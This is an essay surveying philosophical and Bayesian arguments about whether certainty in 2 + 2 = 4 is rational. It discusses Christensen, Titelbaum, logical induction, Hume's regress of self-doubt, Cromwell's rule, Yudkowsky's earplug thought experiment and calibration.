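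Skipper thinks the account is wrong even for the ideal reasoner. After hearing about the drug, the reasoner may have to think that her proof is probably flawed but that T is certainly true. She must then consider herself lucky, since flawed proofs often lead to false conclusions. If this happened with 20 theorems, and each flawed proof had an even chance of reaching a true conclusion, she would have to believe that she had been lucky all 20 times, which had about a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

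In *Christensen on ideal rationality*, Schwarz responds to this kind of worry by suggesting that an ideal reasoner wouldn't rely on proofs at all. She would be certain of T simply because she was coherent, so evidence that she is bad at proofs would be irrelevant. He also raises a puzzle for Christensen about how any evidence could be a reason to doubt a logical truth, since a logical truth follows from any evidence.

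Her certainty would then no longer be lucky, but she would be so unlike a human being that it is hard to see what we could learn from her. People believe that 2 + 2 = 4 because of teaching, memory and counting, any of which can fail. Schwarz himself is inclined to agree that news of unreliable reasoning should lower an ordinary person's confidence. Christensen could also ask his question again, because even this ideal agent might wonder whether whatever keeps her coherent is still working.

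Christensen, Smithies and Skipper disagree about ideally rational agents, but they all think that an ordinary person who hears about the drug should be less than certain of T.

### What else goes if certainty goes

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that certainty about logic is harder to give up than it looks. He starts from a modest principle he calls Confidence, that a person should be at least as confident of a claim as of any other claim that entails it. For example, it would be odd to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. But every claim entails every logical truth, because a logical truth holds whatever else is true. So a person should be at least as confident of a logical truth as of anything else.

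One could limit the principle to truths obvious enough for the person to recognise. This excuses people from being certain of difficult theorems, but it doesn't help anyone who doubts 2 + 2 = 4, which is about as obvious as a truth can be. But Confidence only ranks claims and doesn't set how high the top credence must be. A person could obey it by giving every obvious truth of logic the same credence, slightly below 1, and no other claim a higher one.

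Titelbaum also shows that allowing doubt about logic weakens other rules. Suppose someone has a small doubt, of size c, about the claim that if all humans are mortal, then the human Socrates is mortal. They can then be up to c more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. Learning that Socrates is mortal may also no longer count as evidence that all humans are. Titelbaum concludes that a theory with no certainty about logic would place no constraints on how beliefs fit together.

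That may be true of a theory that allows doubts of any size. But if c is one in a billion, the person can violate the rule about Socrates by at most one in a billion, and in most cases his mortality will still count as evidence. A small doubt seems to weaken the rules only slightly.

The main claim of Titelbaum's paper is the Fixed Point Thesis, that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". Misleading evidence can make it rational to have a false belief about the weather, but on this view never about what rationality requires. He argues from the premise that it is irrational to believe something while believing that rationality forbids you to believe it.

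Suppose the rule is to believe whatever reliable authorities say, and an authority says it is irrational to believe anything on someone else's word. A person who follows the rule will believe this and also have to conclude that believing it is irrational. The rule must therefore make an exception for false claims about rationality. Titelbaum shows that it isn't enough for each rule to exclude claims that contradict that rule alone, because several rules together can lead to the same clash.

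The thesis doesn't directly apply to 2 + 2 = 4, which is a claim about numbers. Titelbaum mentions that something similar might hold for everything we can know without observation, but he doesn't defend this. He also considers only belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, so someone who fully believes that 2 + 2 = 4 but gives a tiny credence to being wrong has not made the kind of mistake he describes.

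### Permission to be certain

Skipper concludes that ideal rationality doesn't require logical omniscience. He suggests that logic may govern how people reason but not which beliefs they end up with. A rational person would then never argue fallaciously, but could still have some doubt about a theorem. He thinks even a perfect reasoner with no evidence about her own reliability could have such doubt, because nobody can learn by pure thought that their mind works perfectly.

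Dogramaci develops a similar alternative for a different reason. He asks how confident we should be that the trillionth digit of pi is a 2. On the standard account, the only rational answers are 0 and 1, because the digit is a matter of mathematics. But one in ten seems sensible for someone who hasn't calculated it.

He replaces the requirement to be coherent with rules that permit particular credences. One rule allows a person who knows a claim, or grasps a proof of it, to be certain of it. The axioms of PA imply that every natural number is the sum of four squares, but someone who accepts the axioms doesn't have to believe this until they or someone they trust has worked through the proof. Permissions become obligations only for questions that interest the person, or ought to. Someone who followed all the rules tirelessly and without error would end up coherent.

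The proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is so short that almost anyone could use this rule to become certain of it. But contrary reasons can defeat Dogramaci's permissions, and he admits in a footnote that self-doubt of Christensen's kind might always defeat this one. He offers no answer, and allows that we might lose certainty while high credences remain rational. His theory deals well with theorems that nobody has worked out, but it doesn't settle whether we can be certain of 2 + 2 = 4.

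### Theories with room for doubt

Dogramaci's rule about certainty adapts a proposal that Ian Hacking made in 1967. Hacking required people to be certain only of what they know, and to add credences only when they know that two claims can't both be true. This removes the problem about rain. Someone who doesn't know that T is a theorem doesn't know that not-T and rain are incompatible, so they don't have to add the two credences. But most people know that 2 + 2 = 4, so Hacking's rule would require them to be certain of it.

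Daniel Garber's 1983 theory allows more doubt. Garber thought it absurd to treat ignorance of mathematics as worse than ignorance of ordinary facts, such as how many volumes are in the Library of Congress. His theory treats some statements about what follows from what as if they were simple factual claims, so a person can be unsure of them. The person must still be certain of truths that depend only on words like "and", "or" and "not". 2 + 2 = 4 isn't one of these, so the theory allows some doubt about it. Haim Gaifman's 2004 theory has a less tidy boundary between what a person may doubt and what they must be certain of, but Titelbaum notes that it too requires each person to be certain of some truths of logic.

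Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more ambitious theory in *Logical Induction* (2016). They describe an algorithm that sets daily prices for shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true, and its price each day is the algorithm's credence in that sentence. Another program proves theorems endlessly. The prices must not allow any trader with an efficiently computable strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

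Suppose the price of a provable sentence stayed at 95 cents forever. Once the program had proved the sentence, a trader could buy a share every day and make five cents on each without any risk. The trader's profits would be unlimited, so the condition rules this out. The same argument works for any price below a dollar, so the price of every provable sentence converges to a dollar, and the price of every disprovable sentence converges to zero. The prices are guaranteed to satisfy the probability axioms only in the limit, so they may be incoherent on any particular day.

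In this theory, a price below 1 means that a calculation is unfinished, not that the calculator may be faulty. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the theorem-proving program never proves a falsehood and that the algorithm runs correctly. The market could also trade shares in "this computer has a faulty memory chip", but even if their price settled at two cents, the price of 2 + 2 = 4 would still converge to 1. In Christensen's terms, the algorithm eventually satisfies LOGIC because it doesn't apply INTEGRATION.

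Garber's approach comes closest to representing a fault in the reasoner. Christensen considers using it to ask how likely the sentence "T" is to be true, given that a person seems to have a proof of it and may have been drugged. Suppose, using invented figures, that they start with a credence of 0.5 and expect to find an apparent proof with 80% probability if T is true, but only 0.1% if it is false. Finding one raises their credence to about 0.999. If they then learn that they may have been drugged, and so raise the 0.1% to 20%, their credence falls to 0.8.

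Christensen objects that Garber's theory still requires certainty about the simplest truths of logic, and he sees no reason why a drug wouldn't affect people's reasoning about those too. He also objects that the calculation uses only the fact that the person seems to have a proof. If an excellent reasoner and a poor one rated their own reasoning equally highly and reached the same conclusion, they would get the same credence, even if only one of them had reasoned correctly. Christensen thinks that the excellent reasoner's confidence is more rational, and that any account of self-doubt should be able to explain why.

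### Regularity

Some philosophers add a rule called regularity, which requires a credence above zero for every possible claim. They reason that nobody should completely rule out something that might be true. One difficulty is that a fair coin could land heads every time in an infinite series of tosses, but standard probability theory gives that outcome a probability of zero.

Regularity doesn't justify doubt about 2 + 2 = 4, because it covers only possible claims and 2 + 2 = 5 is impossible.

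Regularity does apply to "I have a disorder that makes false sums seem obvious", because that could be true. But M, the claim that I believe a particular theorem falsely because of a cognitive mistake, is impossible if the theorem is true. So a coherent person who obeys regularity could have a credence of one in a million that they have the disorder and still be certain that it hasn't misled them about 2 + 2. Their doubt about their own mind would require them to doubt the sum only if something like INTEGRATION were also true.

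One could stretch "possible" to cover anything that a person cannot rule out, including impossible situations in which 2 + 2 = 5. Titelbaum cites an objection that the philosopher Max Cresswell has made for decades: if p and q are both true in some situation but "p and q" isn't, it is unclear what "and" means there. The same problem arises for sums. "2 + 2 = 5" is true in the universe that contains only zero, but not in the sense that anyone who doubts 2 + 2 = 4 has in mind.

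### Are 0 and 1 probabilities at all?

Yudkowsky goes further than regularity in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, where he proposes removing both numbers from the theory. He argues that log odds carry the same information as ordinary probabilities but become infinite at a credence of 1. Since infinity isn't a real number, he suggests that we shouldn't count 1 as a probability either.

Changing the scale can't settle whether a credence of 1 is legitimate, because we can convert the log odds back to the usual scale, where 1 is an ordinary number. But the infinite log odds are a problem for anyone who claims to have become certain of 2 + 2 = 4 by counting many coins, though not for Smithies, who thinks the reason to be certain comes from the truth itself rather than from accumulated evidence.

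Probability theory is also hard to do without the number 1. The probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B. So the probability of A given A is 1, however doubtful A is, as long as its probability isn't zero. And if someone's credence in rain is 0.3 and in no rain is 0.7, their credence in "rain or no rain" has to be 1.

Yudkowsky knows that probabilities normally have to add up to 1, and accepts that mathematicians would have to prove some theorems again without that assumption. He rightly points out that nobody can be certain a die will land on a number from one to six, since it might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor, but "one to six, or something else" still covers every case. He considers using a special symbol for everything he hasn't thought of, but would prefer a theory that didn't need one, which the essay doesn't supply.

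A more modest version of his proposal seems defensible. We can keep 1 as the total that probabilities must add up to, and still deny that anyone should be certain enough of any claim to bet everything they have on it. The probability of A given A is 1, but that doesn't oblige anyone to be certain of A. Anyone who takes this view must accept, though, that their credences don't quite obey the axioms, because the axioms give every truth of logic a probability of 1, and they will have a tiny doubt even about "rain or no rain".

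Another objection is that doubting arithmetic undermines probability theory. Probabilities are numbers, and calculating with them requires addition and division, so if 2 + 2 = 4 is doubtful, any calculation of its probability is doubtful too.

The reply to Reid's complaint about scepticism works here too, because people can rely on a method without being certain of it. A surveyor whose calculator gives one wrong answer in a million can still use it, even to work out how many errors it will make over a career. Similarly, someone with a one-in-a-million doubt about simple arithmetic can still trust their calculations almost completely.

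The objection does show a limit to what such a person can calculate. They can't work out what to expect, or how to bet, on the supposition that 2 + 2 is 5, because they would have no arithmetic left to do it with. They can estimate the chance that their grasp of arithmetic has failed, but only by using the arithmetic they have.

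## Does doubt about one's own reasoning grow until no confidence is left?

An estimate of how reliably someone reasons is itself a piece of reasoning, so it may be wrong too. After the second judgment, about how reliable the person calculating is, Hume demanded a third about how well the person had made the second, a fourth about the third, and so on without end. He held that because each judgment is only probable, each one weakens the original belief, even if it is favourable. However strong the belief was at first, and however little each doubt weakened it, he concluded that there would eventually "remain nothing of the original probability".

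If Hume was right, a doubt about 2 + 2 = 4 could not stay at one in a billion. That figure is only an estimate, and doubts about the estimate would keep increasing the original doubt.

Hume didn't expect his argument to make anyone believe nothing. He wrote that nature compels people to judge just as it compels them to breathe, and that after the first couple of steps the thinking becomes too strained to have much effect on what they believe. But this explains only why people ignore the argument, and Hume still thought there was no error in it.

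### Multiplying the doubts

*The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2020) describes how philosophers have usually put the argument into mathematical form. The title is the philosopher David Stove's verdict on the argument. Suppose someone adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Let A be the claim that this sum is correct. They trust their arithmetic enough to believe B, that A is at least 75% probable. They aren't certain of B either, so they believe C, that B is at least 75% probable, and so on.

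On the usual reconstruction, the probability of A is:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B)

P(B) is in turn P(B given C) × P(C), so each new doubt adds a factor:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B given C) × P(C given D) × …

If every factor is 0.99, the product is about 0.90 after ten levels, 0.37 after 100 and 0.00004 after 1,000. It approaches zero as the number of levels grows without limit.

The philosophers C. S. Peirce and W. V. Quine replied that a product of numbers below 1 need not tend to zero. If the factors approach 1 fast enough, the product levels off above zero. For example, 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × … stays above 0.988 however many factors are included. Reid had made a similar point in 1785, comparing Hume's argument to the ancient one that Achilles can never overtake an old man with a head start. If the old man starts 1,000 paces ahead and walks half as fast, Achilles has to cover 1,000 paces,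 then 500, then 250, and so on. These infinitely many stages add up to 2,000 paces, so Achilles catches him there.

This reply is mathematically correct but does little to weaken Hume's argument, because it requires a person to be more confident at each level than at the one before. Few people could be surer of their ninth judgment about themselves than of their second. Robert Fogelin defends Hume by answering that the argument needs only some fixed minimum chance of error at every level, which is enough to drive the product to zero, and Millican finds this answer reasonable.

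### The missing term

Peijnenburg and Atkinson find a more basic mistake, which is that the first formula is wrong. It counts the cases in which B is true and A is true, but leaves out those in which B is false and A is true anyway. Someone who has overrated their arithmetic may still have added correctly, or made two slips that cancelled out. The rule of total probability includes both:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B)

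Suppose P(A given B) is 0.99 and P(A given not-B) is 0.5, with the same figures at every level. At first the person takes B for granted, so their credence in A is 0.99. Then they doubt B but take C for granted, which makes P(B) 0.99. Their credence in A becomes 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.9851. Next they doubt C but take D for granted, and so on.

| Levels of doubt | Product only | Total probability |
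|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9900 | 0.9900 |
| 2 | 0.9801 | 0.9851 |
| 3 | 0.9703 | 0.9827 |
| 5 | 0.9510 | 0.9809 |
| 10 | 0.9044 | 0.9804 |
| 100 | 0.3660 | 0.9804 |
| without end | 0 | 0.9804 |

The right-hand column settles at the credence x that another level of doubt would leave unchanged. This means x = 0.99x + 0.5(1 − x), so x = 0.5/0.51, or about 0.9804.

Each further doubt here has a little under half the effect of the one before, so the effects shrink toward zero. Doubting B lowers the credence in A by 0.0049, doubting C lowers it by another 0.0024, and the next doubt lowers it by 0.0012. After ten levels, changing the person's credence in the topmost claim from 0 to 1 would change the credence in A by less than 0.001.

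Further doubts can even raise a credence. Peijnenburg and Atkinson give an example in which the two conditional probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, and the person initially thinks each new claim is as likely to be false as true. As doubts are added, the person's credence in A rises from 0.55 towards 0.6.

One could object that Hume never meant the probability to reach zero in the modern sense, since a credence of zero in A is certainty that the sum is wrong, an odd conclusion for a sceptic. Millican argues that Hume used a different scale, measuring the force of evidence roughly as the successes minus the failures, divided by the total. Zero on that scale means that the evidence is evenly balanced, which is 0.5 on the modern scale.

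The corrected formula can produce this result. If P(A given not-B) is changed from 0.5 to 0.01 and the other figures stay the same, the credence in A falls to about 0.57 after 100 levels and eventually to 0.5. Something similar happens when a message passes down a long line of people, each of whom occasionally reverses it. Millican suggests that Hume may have had such chains of testimony in mind, since Hume discusses them earlier in the *Treatise* and refers forward to this argument.

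So the second term preserves confidence in the belief only if it is large enough, which depends on how likely the answer is to be right when the person has misjudged their own reliability. In arithmetic, the answer is usually still quite likely to be right. Someone who thinks they get 95% of sums right, when the true figure is 90%, has misjudged their reliability but probably has the right answer. Setting this probability at 0.01 would mean that people who misjudge their reliability almost always get the sum wrong, and nothing in Hume's argument supports that.

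### Which way the next doubt pushes

Hume assumed that every new judgment, even a favourable one, lowers confidence. Reid thought this contradicted both logic and common sense. He compared the first judgment to the testimony of a credible witness, and the second to an inquiry into the witness's character. If the inquiry turns up nothing bad, it should strengthen the testimony, although the inquiry could be mistaken too.

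Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, add that a person who may have misjudged their own reliability may have set it too low rather than too high. One might also expect a doubt about an earlier doubt to restore some of the confidence that the earlier one removed, though Hume clearly denies this. The paper works out three mathematical versions of the regress and finds that in each one it can extinguish the belief. But it can also leave the belief partly intact, make it swing up and down forever, or strengthen it. The outcome depends on the facts of the case, so the "rules of logic" that Hume appealed to can't settle it.

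Doubt about an estimate can leave a credence unchanged. Suppose someone solving quadratic equations thinks they are equally likely to have an accuracy rate of 93% or 97%. Their credence that their latest answer is right should be the average, 95%. Learning that 95% was "only an estimate" gives them no reason to lower it.

Some defenders of Hume reply that the regress widens the margin of error around the estimate, rather than lowering the estimate itself, until the range is too wide to be informative. Millican objects that this doesn't fit Hume's view that beliefs have definite degrees of strength. The reply also seems to leave open how confident to be in practice, because someone deciding how much to bet on their answer still has to choose one figure.

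Reid also accused Hume of counting the same doubt twice. A person can be unsure both about a matter of fact, such as tomorrow's weather, and about their own judgment of it. But a theorem of Euclid has no uncertainty of its own, so the only doubt is whether they have judged the proof correctly. Reid compared adding this doubt again to entering the same item twice in an account.

He did allow that someone who began by thinking themselves infallible should become less confident on finding out otherwise. But sensible people know before they start that they are fallible and which questions they are more likely to get wrong, so their first judgment already takes this into account. In *Reasoning* (2006), Jonathan Bennett's modernised version of the essay, Reid says that hardly anything carries less danger of error than a short, plain and well-examined proof, except perhaps affirming a self-evident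 axiom.

### Whether reason requires the regress

Millican's main objection is that nobody has to begin the regress. He returns to the solver of quadratic equations who is right 95% of the time and would pay $50 to insure against a $1,000 mistake. The offer of insurance gives the solver a good reason to estimate their reliability. Without it, a worried solver would do better to check the equation again.

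If they now wonder whether 95% is right, the obvious thing to do is recount their record. If the recount gives 97%, they should pay only $30. They have corrected the estimate without forming any general view of how good they are at making such estimates.

A general view of that sort could help in unusual circumstances. For example, the solver may have estimated their reliability many times before and been told each time that the figure was three percentage points too high. They should then reduce 95% to 92% and pay $80. They would still have no reason to change their answer to the equation, because 92% is far better than they could do by guessing another one. To go up another level, they would need a record of how accurate their past corrections were, which almost nobody has.

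Millican points out that the regress soon reaches questions for which there is no record of successes and failures like the one Hume relied on. Where there is relevant experience, it counts against continuing the regress, since people generally reason less well about abstract questions about their own thinking than about the kinds of problem they have practised. Millican conjectures that Hume came to see this himself. Hume's *Enquiry* of 1748 omits the argument and uses far more worked examples than the *Treatise*, so he may have tried to find an example for the regress and failed.

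Ted Morris, one of Hume's defenders, replies that it is "sheer dogmatism" to assess a judgment and then refuse to assess that assessment, unless something shows that assessments at that stage are infallible. Henry Allison agrees that a fully responsible reasoner would have no principled place to stop assessing.

A person can stop at any level, even though no level is special, if they expect further checking to make too little difference to matter. They don't have to claim that their last judgment was infallible. In the example with 0.99 and 0.5, stopping after three levels gives a credence only 0.0023 higher than going on forever would.

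Some defenders, including Annette Baier and Morris, say that Hume was showing what would happen if people relied on reason alone, not recommending the regress. On this reading, since people do have beliefs, belief must depend on something else, such as custom or feeling. This may well be part of what Hume was doing, but Millican replies that it doesn't excuse the argument. If reason never required the regress, the survival of our beliefs can't show that they rest on something other than reason.

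### A doubt of one in a billion

Suppose a person gives 2 + 2 = 4 a credence of 1 − 10^-9 if their judgment of their own reliability is right, and 0.5 if it is wrong. If the same figures apply to their judgment of that judgment, and so on without end, their doubt that 2 + 2 = 4 rises from one in a billion to about two in a billion.

This example is too kind, because nobody could be that sure of each judgment about their own reliability. It's more realistic to suppose that they estimate their chance of being wrong about the sum at one in a billion, but have only 90% confidence in this estimate. If the estimate is wrong, they think the chance of error might be one in a million. Their total doubt is then:

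0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^-7

That is one in ten million, about 100 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the estimate was wrong. Hume is closer to being right here than he was about quadratic equations. An estimate of 95% can be too high or too low by similar amounts, but an error rate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion and too low by far more. So doubting a very small error rate will usually increase the doubt about the sum.

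But even if further reflection destroyed all confidence in the first estimate, the doubt would rise only to one in a million, the figure the person gave for the case in which that estimate was wrong. They can question that figure too, and may decide they should have allowed for something worse, such as a serious mental disorder. Their doubt then depends on the probability of the disorder and the harm it would do to their simple arithmetic, both of which may be small. So a small doubt about 2 + 2 = 4 can stay small, though perhaps not as small as first estimated.

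## What evidence could lower confidence in 2 + 2 = 4?

Someone with a tiny doubt about 2 + 2 = 4 can increase it if they find a reason to. Someone whose credence is exactly 1 can't, at least if they follow Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a credence. For a claim H and new evidence E, the rule is:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

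If P(H) is 1, then P(not-H) is 0 and the last term disappears. The top and bottom are then the same, so the new credence is still 1, whatever the evidence was. The exception is evidence that has probability 0 if H is true, because the formula then becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to avoid credences of 0 and 1 for this reason. He called the advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". If someone gives zero credence to the moon being made of green cheese, Lindley wrote, armies of astronauts bringing back green cheese will not convince them. UC Santa Cruz's statistics course *STAT 131* teaches the rule as a warning that people can use Bayes's theorem in a way that stops them learning. In practice, checks on a statistical model often show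 that its starting assumptions need changing, and *Cromwell's principle idealized under the theory of large deviations* points out that Bayes's theorem could not change them if they had a probability of 100%.

No finite amount of evidence produces certainty. As Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* observes, anyone certain that 2 + 2 = 4 would need to have been certain before making any observations, which means before birth. That would be strange, since children have to learn the sum.

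Lindley made an exception for logic and mathematics, and allowed 2 + 2 = 4 a probability of 1. This is natural enough, since being unable to change one's mind does no harm if the claim can't be false. In *For Bayes*, Crocker rejects all four versions of the exception he considers, because he thinks that for anyone who isn't omniscient, even simple mathematics is not certain in the demanding sense the theory requires.

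A story in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3* (2007) supports Crocker. While memorising tables in first grade, the commenter somehow learned that 11 − 6 = 7, and believed it until university, where a teaching assistant circled it in red. The commenter took six coins away from eleven and did not have seven left. The belief also conflicted with neighbouring sums such as 11 − 4 = 7. Twenty years later, 11 − 6 = 7 still felt so familiar that the commenter worked out the answer every time.

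Lindley's exception covers only true sums, but people have to apply it to sums that seem true to them. This commenter could have given 11 − 6 = 7 a credence of 1 in good faith, and under Bayes's rule no number of coins would then have lowered that credence.

### Two earplugs and two earplugs

Yudkowsky wrote the essay in reply to a reader, Cihan Baran, who could not conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false and suggested that his belief in it was therefore unconditional. Yudkowsky can't conceive of one either, but he says he can easily imagine a situation that would *convince* him that 2 + 2 = 3.

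One morning he takes out two earplugs, puts them down next to two others, and finds three, although none has appeared or disappeared. He remembers that 2 + 2 is supposed to be 4. But when he pictures the earplugs, two and two make three, and getting four would need an extra one from nowhere. When he pictures taking two from three, two are left, though he remembers that 3 − 2 = 1. A pocket calculator and Google both give 3. In his copy of *1984*, Winston writes that freedom is the freedom to say that two plus two equals three.

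At first, Yudkowsky says, he would be "very, very, very confused" and would look for some reason why he remembered 4. A neurological fault, possibly caused by a sneeze, might have raised every sum in his memory by one. Or someone might be interfering with him through hypnosis, or through a computer simulation he lives in. Even then, he would think it more likely that they had altered his memory than that 2 + 2 was really 4. Physical observation, visualisation and other people's agreement would together persuade him that 2 + 2 = 3, just as they now persuade him that it is 4.

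Some readers took him to be talking only about earplugs. He replied in the comments that he meant the theorem itself. He said he would come to believe that PA is consistent, that it proves SS0 + SS0 = SSS0, and that it does not prove SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0. He added that a sane person isn't supposed to end up believing this if it is false.

He also said that he never expects to meet such evidence, and someone as confident as he is could not consistently expect it. A person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone sees a one-in-a-million chance of meeting evidence that would reasonably lower their credence in the sum to 0.01. Even if their later credence would otherwise be 1, their credence now can be at most:

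0.000001 × 0.01 + 0.999999 × 1 = 0.99999901

So someone with a credence of 1 − 10^-12 can imagine the earplugs in as much detail as they like, but must put the chance of being persuaded by such evidence at no more than about one in a trillion.

Another commenter defends Yudkowsky by reversing the story. Imagine a mind built so that two and two seem to make three. It keeps putting two pairs of objects together and counting four, and it can find no mistake in the proofs it meets that 2 + 2 = 4. Eventually it ought to suspect that its own mental picture is wrong. If we agree, we can't also recommend never giving up a sum that seems obvious, because that policy would prevent this mind from correcting its error. I think this is the best argument in the thread for keeping the belief open to revision, though it leaves open how much evidence a revision should require.

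### Do earplugs bear on the theorem?

The longest dispute in the comments is about what could count as evidence. One commenter argues that the chance of error in an argument falls as the argument gets shorter and more people check it, but should never reach zero, even for the alleged proof of SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 after billions of checks. The commenter reasons that people often mistake other statements for theorems of Peano arithmetic, so it at least makes sense to suppose that everyone has done so here.

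An opponent replies that PA contains no claims about pebbles or earplugs. If two pebbles and two pebbles made three, we would learn that PA doesn't describe pebbles, but the theorem would still hold. Only finding an error in the proof could show that the theorem was wrong.

Physics provides a real case in which combining 2 and 2 gives 3. According to relativity, speeds u and v in the same direction combine to give (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light, rather than u + v. If we measure speeds in units of about 0.289c, combining a speed of 2 with a speed of 2 gives a speed of 3. Physicists concluded that addition was the wrong operation for combining speeds, not that 2 + 2 = 3.

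But the opponent goes too far in treating objects as irrelevant. The eleven coins corrected a false belief about subtraction, and it would have been unreasonable to conclude instead that subtraction doesn't apply to coins. A written proof is also made of objects. Another commenter asks how anyone could reliably write more than three symbols in a row if two things next to two things made three. And someone who reports finding an error in the proof is reporting an experience, and may be mistaken. Finding an apparent flaw is much better evidence about the theorem than watching earplugs, but it has to be weighed like any other evidence.

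Another commenter objects that nobody who understands PA could be convinced that SS0 + SS0 = SSS0, because the meanings of the symbols settle the answer. Damaging someone's brain until they said the answer was 3 would be manipulating them rather than convincing them.

There is some protection in understanding, as an exchange further down the thread shows. One reader imagines a fault in the visual system that makes SS next to SS look like SSS. Another replies that a derivation need not involve counting a row of S's. It can move them across one at a time:

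SS0 + SS0 → S0 + SSS0 → 0 + SSSS0 → SSSS0

Someone who could never see more than three S's would read the third expression as 0 + SSS0. They could then compare it with the one before and notice that the first number had lost an S but the second hadn't gained one. For the fault to go unnoticed, it would also have to spoil the comparison, and probably a good deal else. Such an extensive fault is less likely than a simple one, but not impossible.

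The distinction between convincing and manipulating is fair, and learning that someone had tampered with my brain would not be evidence that 2 + 2 = 3. But the victim may be unable to tell whether they were convinced or manipulated. A deceiver could also leave a person's reasoning alone and supply fake earplugs, a rigged calculator and a reprinted novel. Misleading evidence would then have convinced that person in the ordinary sense. So the first commenter is right that some chance of error remains, but the earplugs should increase it very little, as the opponents argue.

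### A wrong sum or a trick?

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thinks someone in Yudkowsky's position is much more likely to be deluded now than to have been deluded their whole life. Another agrees, from experience of dreams, that it is easier to be confused about what is happening now than about the broad structure of one's memories. A third replies that memories are easily distorted too.

We can compare the two explanations with Bayes's rule, using numbers invented for illustration. The calculation treats an error in the sum as an ordinary uncertain claim, which the standard probability axioms don't allow if the sum is a theorem.

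| Explanation | Credence beforehand | Chance of the earplug experience if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have always been wrong about the sum | 10^-20 | 1 | 10^-20 |
| I am hallucinating or being tricked | 10^-6 | 1 in 1,000 | 10^-9 |

The experience is 1,000 times as probable if the sum is wrong as it is if there is a trick. But a trick was 10^14 times as likely as a wrong sum beforehand, so it is still 10^11 times as likely afterwards, or 110 decibels.

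If these are the only two explanations, the person's credence that the sum is wrong rises a billionfold, from 10^-20 to about 10^-11, which still leaves them 99.999999999% confident that 2 + 2 = 4. Their credence in a trick changes most in absolute terms, from one in a million to near certainty. They should also consider more ordinary explanations, such as a miscount or an earplug that rolled under the bed. If the prior times the likelihood for these were 10^-5, the credence in a wrong sum would be only about 10^-15.

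The physicist E. T. Jaynes made the same kind of comparison for extrasensory perception (ESP) in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012). He said experiments with a Mrs Stewart could never convince him that she had ESP, although he did not give the possibility a probability of zero. Other explanations, such as deception, were more plausible to begin with and could account for the same results. More sensational results would only make him more confident that someone was cheating.

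### What it would take

For the wrong sum to become as probable as the trick, further evidence must favour it by a factor of 10^11, or about 37 bits. Repeating the experiment can supply this evidence only if a trick would be unlikely to produce the same result each time. If a trick had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of producing each repetition, four more mornings with the earplugs would be enough. But someone who has hallucinated three earplugs once may well do so again, and a trickster who has swapped them once can swap them again. If either explanation makes a repetition almost certain, the repetition gives almost no reason to favour the wrong sum over that explanation.

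*Too good to be true* (2016) finds the same effect in police identity parades. Suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and there is a 1% chance that the parade is so biased that witnesses nearly always pick the suspect. Then no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain, because a biased parade would also tend to produce complete agreement.

The useful evidence would be whatever is hard to produce with a trick. A medical examination might rule out some disorders. Strangers who didn't know the purpose of the test could count the earplugs separately and write down their answers. Each result would make a limited trick less plausible, though a person can also hallucinate a doctor or a witness.

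The most relevant evidence would be a specific error in the derivation. One commenter imagines noticing that the proof uses the rule x + Sy = S(x + y), when the "correct" rule is Sx + Sy = S(x + y), which gives 3. The commenter would become slightly more confident that 2 + 2 = 3, but would still think it more likely that they had made a mistake than that everyone who checked the proof before them had made one.

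That caution is justified, because the "correct" rule leads to conflicting answers. It turns 2 + 2 into the successor of 1 + 1, which is 3 if 1 + 1 is 2. But applying the same rule to 1 + 1 gives 1, which makes 2 + 2 equal 2. A real error would have to survive checks like this one. Other people would have to find it independently, and someone would have to explain why so many had missed it and how shopkeepers and engineers had managed with the wrong answer.

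Even all this might not be enough, because a powerful enough deceiver could fake it. Suppose a person gives a credence of 10^-12 to there being a deceiver who could and would fake every check they might try, and 10^-20 to the sum being wrong. Whatever the checks show, the deceiver stays 10^8 times as likely as the wrong sum. The person could end up doubting nearly everything around them and still hardly doubt that 2 + 2 = 4.

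These results depend heavily on the starting figures. If the person's initial credence in a wrong sum were 10^-8 instead of 10^-20, a single morning with the earplugs would make a wrong sum ten times as likely as the trick. Someone was right to change their mind about 11 − 6, a seldom-used sum, on the evidence of a handful of coins and a teaching assistant's red-pen mark. A person can use Bayes's rule to revise a starting figure for 2 + 2, but the rule doesn't determine what that figure should be.

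## How can the chance of error in so simple a sum be estimated?

One way to test an initial estimate of the doubt about 2 + 2 = 4 is to check calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence turn out true. If a person is well calibrated, about 99 of every 100 claims they call 99% certain are true.

People tend to do badly on this test when they are very confident. In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them state the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of a million to one, they were still wrong several times in a hundred.

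### Ten thousand equally certain statements

In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky applies the same test to arithmetic. He takes 99.99% confidence that 2 + 2 = 4 to mean that someone could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and about one error. He thinks this might just be possible for 2 + 2 = 4, because the sum is extremely simple, fits what people see when they count things, and is almost universally taken for granted. He doubts that anyone could do it for claims like "53 is a prime number". The other statements couldn't all be about primes, since each would need its own method of checking, and he expects that more than one of the 10,000 would be wrong.

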